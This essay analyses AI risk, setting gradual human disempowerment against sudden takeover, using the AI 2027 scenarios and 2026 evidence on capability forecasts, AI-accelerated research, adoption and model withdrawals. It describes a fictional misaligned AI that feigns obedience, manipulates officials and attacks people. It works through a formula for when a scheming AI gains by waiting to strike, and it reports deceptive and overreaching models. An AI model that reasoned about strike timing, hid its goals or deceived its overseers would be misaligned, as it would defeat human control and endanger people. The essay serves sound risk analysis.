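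By 2029 in this story, everyone has enough to live on, some from makeshift government jobs and others from a generous basic income. They can see that within a few years AI and robots will do almost everything, and the government will get almost all its revenue from AI companies, as an oil state does from oil. People are becoming economically unnecessary. Institutions still serve them because the tiny circle of people who control the AI allow it, so people remain dependent on that circle even though the authority has ended the competition.

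Everything then depends on the committee and its AI. Before the 2028 election, the members agree to give both main parties equal help from the AI, partly out of principle and partly because they fear whistleblowers. They also release an AI secretly instructed to make the public feel better about AI. They can't be sure their own AI is safe, because it wrote most of the tests used to show that it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, but they don't recommend it.

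Such an authority wouldn't necessarily become a dictatorship, since voters could remove some of its officials, at least while elections stayed fair. But it would need enormous power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that stopping companies and countries from using AI would require far more intrusive rules than stopping them from developing it. If he is right, people would have good reason to fear a government strong enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

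### If people keep control and competition resumes

A fast takeoff could also go fairly well, with developers solving alignment and nobody staging a coup or limiting the competition. Mowshowitz calls everything up to this point "Phase 1". In Phase 2, people have to stay in control while AI gets further ahead of them at essentially everything. He expects them to fail by default, and thinks gradual disempowerment usually follows in worlds that survive Phase 1.

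By his argument, a fast takeoff only postpones the problem, even if every AI is obedient. If everyone owns a superintelligent AI that obeys only its owner, owners who insist on approving every decision will still lose business to those who don't, as Critch's steel company did.

After a fast takeoff, AI is already better at every job, so workers get no period in which they could use rising pay and scarce skills to win concessions. On the other hand, people would have superintelligent advisers they could trust. Mowshowitz thinks asking these advisers how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work. He prefers this to asking an untested AI to solve its own alignment, though he wouldn't want it to be the main plan. People might do something irreversible before they asked, such as making the strongest models available to everyone.

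Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" disempowerment can still take only a few years, as can a "slow" takeoff. He notes that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the process could take 5 to 10 years, and adds that the point of no return could easily come sooner. He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away but human extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robots are hard to build. A country that votes every four years would hold one or two elections in Todd's period, and perhaps none before the point of no return.

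### Dependence first, then a strike

The darker ending of *AI 2027* combines gradual dependence with a sudden takeover. By June 2027, OpenBrain's AI advises the company on how to divide its resources and deal with the government. Staff are reluctant to rely on it, but gradually become less so because of its good record on short-term decisions. By September, a newer system, Agent-4, controls much of the company's daily work, including the computer security that should help contain it. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

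Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Almost everyone in government who has access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day, and officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. It could already attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules, gives excellent advice and quietly trades favours. People probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, a month of booming growth and unusually friendly politics.

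Agent-5 reaches the public only in 2028. Many people lose their jobs, but tax revenue rises sharply and politicians who take Agent-5's advice are generous to the unemployed. By late 2029, most people either work only for show or live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, the AI that replaced Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

People therefore lose control about two and a half years before the attack, and the company and the government become dependent well before the wider economy does. Their lives also get better almost until the end. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop serving people who are no longer needed, but a misaligned AI waiting to attack would have good reason to keep everyone content, so people could not rely on falling incomes or worse public services as warning signs.

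*AI 2027* is a story, though a carefully prepared one that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in November 2025 that when they published it, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts but earlier than their median. They also argue that the political part would still make sense if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the growing dependence easier to believe than the attack, which requires robot factories around the world and a dozen new biological weapons.

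Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect a misaligned AI to seem aligned and then strike without warning, because this would work better than taking control slowly. The public already distrusts AI and would probably react if it saw AI taking control, whereas AI can decide and act much faster than governments.

When it would strike depends on what it gains by waiting. Let p be the chance that a strike would succeed now, g the amount by which that chance rises each month, and h the monthly chance that people discover the plan or replace the system. If delay costs nothing else, waiting another month is worthwhile roughly as long as

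g / p > h

Suppose an AI's strike has a 60 percent chance of success (p), which rises by 2 percentage points a month (g), and the AI has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each month. Then g/p is 3.3 percent, which is higher than the monthly chance of discovery, so the AI should wait. Once p reaches 95 percent and g falls to half a point, g/p is about 0.5 percent, which is lower than the chance of discovery, so the AI should strike.

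An AI that waits to take over becomes more likely to succeed, largely because people come to depend on it more. If companies and ministries hand over their work voluntarily, the AI doesn't have to weaken people openly, which critics may be right to call foolish. But rapid progress could make waiting riskier, because a better system might replace the AI within months. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 settles for a deal partly because it expects the American system to overtake it.

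The same thing could happen after a slow takeoff, as in Christiano's Part II. Suppose a country has relied for ten years on AI that mostly did its job, and then a misaligned model replaces it in a routine upgrade. To stop a takeover, officials would have to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI writes their intelligence reports, conducts their negotiations and runs their police, they would need its help with all three. Gradual disempowerment would then have made a sudden takeover more likely. Buying AI from several developers would help, provided their models didn't share the same faults.

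This complicates dividing the total risk between the two dangers. *AI 2027* describes a sudden takeover in 2030 if the attack marks the loss of control. If the last chance to prevent the attack marks it instead, people lost control by the end of 2027, mostly through decisions that executives and officials were entitled to make. Two experts who both expect exactly this sequence of events could therefore disagree about which danger is larger.

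## Up to December 2026: how fast AI is advancing, how far it has spread and who can still stop it

At the end of 2026, AI was improving quickly but fairly steadily on public tests. It did noticeably worse at real work than on those tests, and forecasters disagreed about whether the steady improvement would last another year.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

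At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a ministry took a year to choose an AI system, the models on sale by then could handle tasks ten times as long as the models it had tested could. This progress is smooth, as a slow takeoff requires, but it leaves institutions very little time to adapt.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR treats the time people need for each task as precisely known, although some estimates rest on only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that it always changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could really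 be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Even an error that large would equal only a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled testers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

Equal increases in task length don't always represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the older progress was less impressive than it looked, but this gives little reason to discount the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already above 30 minutes.

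### Judgement and real work

METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train AI on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. METR's November report also included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

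Christiano's Part I depends on AI doing better at tasks that are easy to score than at tasks that are hard to score. This difference may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

AI also does worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time, extrapolated from METR's measurements, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated task length was 33 times the length AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times the length it could handle at Google.

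If both figures doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work at OpenAI about 18 months behind the benchmarks. That would delay the effects of AI but not prevent them. A wider gap would mean a longer delay, and Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be a long period of useful but limited AI. These findings suggest that AI is useful but limited now, though they can't show how long that will last.

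### What unreliable AI makes more likely

In an October 2026 essay, *Will AI Harm Us? Part 2*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg argues that AI's unreliability makes a takeover unlikely and slower harm more likely.

Suppose a takeover requires 100 steps, AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The plan would then work about 0.6 percent of the time. A benefits office that used equally reliable AI would get one claim in twenty wrong. These errors could harm thousands of people, but the office might accept them because the AI was cheap.

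The plan is much more likely to succeed if the AI can notice a failed step and try again. With one retry per step, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole plan succeeds 78 percent of the time. A takeover might offer fewer second chances than ordinary work, since a failed attempt to seize a weapons factory would raise the alarm. Still, in July 2026 many OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so large numbers of imperfect systems can already take part in a sudden event.

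Skorburg's premise also counts against gradual disempowerment, because the benefits office would still need staff to find and correct the AI's mistakes. Unreliable AI could therefore do a lot of slow harm while people kept most of their influence. If he is right, slow harm makes up a larger share of the total risk, but people aren't necessarily more likely to lose control gradually. His argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

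### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Steady progress could turn into a fast takeoff if AI takes over the work of improving AI. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how far this had gone at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

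Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (about 2 to the power 0.8). That put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

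They focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates for it:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
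| Extend the productivity gains that AI developers' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

These methods aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and the earliest date depends directly on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation would give an AI-driven speed-up by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

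In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts much more readily that AI will soon do all AI research than that progress will then keep accelerating, even without more computing power, until it produces superintelligence.

The second requires a feedback loop with three links. More capable AI has to add research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce still more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence strengthens the case for the first link a lot and for the third a little. The second link could still fail because researchers need computers for their experiments, and a million AI researchers waiting for the same computers would accomplish little. He thinks the strongest version of this objection is wrong because progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power. A shortage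 of computers could still slow research later.

Even if the loop fails, he expects full automation of AI research to double or triple the pace of progress, which he doesn't think society could handle.

### Google's different result

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

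In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). AI can help a great deal without pushing progress above its usual trend if other sources of progress are running out. It is also possible that things changed within a month.

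Whether rivals keep pace depends partly on how much their rates of improvement differ. If two companies start level and one improves twice as fast as the other, then after a year the slower company will need another year to get to where the faster one already is, unless it can copy some of its rival's discoveries.

In October, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score of 53, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But a company whose AI is speeding up its research may keep its strongest models to itself for a while, so public scores could hide a growing lead.

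The three sets of evidence point to different takeoffs. Google's result fits a slow takeoff, while METR's time horizons fit one that is smooth but short. The AI Futures Project expects AI to go from doing all AI research to doing all white-collar work within months, perhaps before the end of 2027. For nearly everyone outside the AI labs, that would be a fast takeoff.

Other forecasts are longer. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical of the shorter forecasts. A few extra years would give firms and governments more time to hand work over to AI or decide not to.

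### How many people use AI and what they use it for

AI has spread to a large fraction of the world's population. OpenAI said in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people use its products each week, compared with more than 800 million ChatGPT users a year earlier. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added.

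User numbers are a poor measure of dependence on AI, because someone who asks it for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who runs a business with it. Kulveit and colleagues propose more useful measures. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* lists AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in making policy and law. A country could have very high user numbers and still score close to zero on most of these.

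The American labour share is only a rough measure of how much the economy still needs people. Even at its record low, more than half of business output goes to workers, so the economy is still some way from not needing them.

Better evidence comes from inside firms. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report from MIT, whose researchers studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

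This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted when they wrote that a growing share of work would be controlling AI. It also counts against the simplest version of gradual disempowerment, in which firms replace people outright. But the sample of more than 20 companies is small, and workers who supervise a process may not have much influence over it.

Supervision can also get worse over time. According to EconoTimes, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warns that someone who repeatedly has to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that people may lose the skills they need to supervise a system that has run by itself for a long time. Suppose a factory supervisor approves 200 adjustments a day and finds one mistake a month. After a year she will probably be approving them without reading them, but the company will still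 count her as a supervisor.

### Chinese models in American firms

A dispute about Chinese AI is an early sign of how hard it might be to reverse adoption. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

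The chairs want to restrict these models, so they have a reason to emphasise how hard the models would be to remove later. But their explanation of why firms adopt the models is plausible, and it resembles the banks' game.

The chairs are also describing a change from one AI model to another. Putting people back in charge would probably be harder, since the company would have to hire and train them as well as remove the software. If an ordinary change of supplier really takes years, firms may already be becoming dependent on AI faster than they could reverse it, though a delay of a few years is not permanent. The chairs recommend acting early by keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and by building American alternatives, which would reduce dependence on China but not on AI.

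### Losing oneself in a conversation

AI can also weaken people's control over their own lives through individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude using software that protects users' privacy. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

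They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. In their example, a resident has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

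The researchers couldn't see what most users went on to do, so they mainly looked for conversations with the potential to cause such harm. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300, or around 5,000 conversations in a sample of this size. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health.

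In some extreme conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories about being persecuted, or declared that someone they knew was "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote whole romantic exchanges, including emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and users appeared to send the messages word for word. Some later regretted sending messages that they felt weren't their own.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its AI to earn more thumbs-ups, as a proxy goal, could therefore make it more likely to tell people what to do. Competition might not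 correct this, because the most affected users may also be the most satisfied.

None of this is yet a loss of influence over institutions, and either kind of disempowerment can occur without the other. Someone who lets Claude write his love letters still earns a wage, his employer still needs him, and he can vote or join a strike. The accountants who lose their jobs to AI could understand accurately what is happening and have values of their own, but have no way to affect what firms or governments do.

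Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. Their definition also excludes some changes that matter a great deal for institutions. They don't count losing a skill as disempowering if people can still understand the world and act on their values without it, as when someone with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. The water operators who forgot how to work the valves by hand might not count as disempowered either, but the city would no longer be able to do without the software.

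The two kinds could still be connected. Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI competes by itself. If these teams' work didn't reflect the values of the people in them, the economy could drift away from what people want while everyone still had a job. Similarly, if millions of voters asked the same few models which candidate was the better person, they would still vote, but with less independent judgement. The study didn't measure either effect.

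### Withdrawing or withholding a model

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people could still stop particular AI models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order on access to new models called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

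OpenAI then shelved one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters attributed this explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. According to AI Forecast Ledger, OpenAI also said in October that it no longer trains its most advanced models on the live internet because of the risks.

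These cases support Shulman's and Davidson's point that a few governments and companies can still act. The models ran on computers that the developers controlled, so one decision could remove them everywhere, without officials having to persuade each bank or hospital to stop using them.

The interventions were also brief. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI released the later GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A pause of a few weeks doesn't show whether a government could keep a model off the market for years while companies abroad kept selling theirs.

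Withdrawing a new model also works better against a sudden takeover than against gradual disempowerment. It can keep a dangerous capability out of use, and few organisations depend on the model yet. But older models keep running, so if a ministry already uses AI to decide benefit claims, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't change how it decides them. To reverse the handover of decisions to AI, a government would have to withdraw models that firms and its own departments had relied on for years, and some of the people who use those models would have to ask for this.

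Lifland and colleagues want developers to go much further than they did in 2026, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training one, and perhaps the model itself. Stopping the original developer would then no longer be enough.

A model can spread beyond its developer's control without being stolen if the developer publishes its weights. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Artificial Analysis scored it 55, two points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and it cost half as much to use as Opus. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer can't take them back. A government that wanted to withdraw the model would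 have to find everyone running it, including companies in other countries.

Governments would still have some control. Large models need powerful computers, and officials can inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity more easily than search every laptop. They could also forbid banks and hospitals to use a model, as the House chairs propose for federal contractors. But downloadable models move control from a few developers to thousands of users, and Mowshowitz expected that governments would then need much more intrusive rules. Unlike the order to Anthropic, which took effect at one company, an order to remove Kimi would have to reach every firm that had built something on it. Some of those firms would have competitors in countries that hadn't issued such an order.
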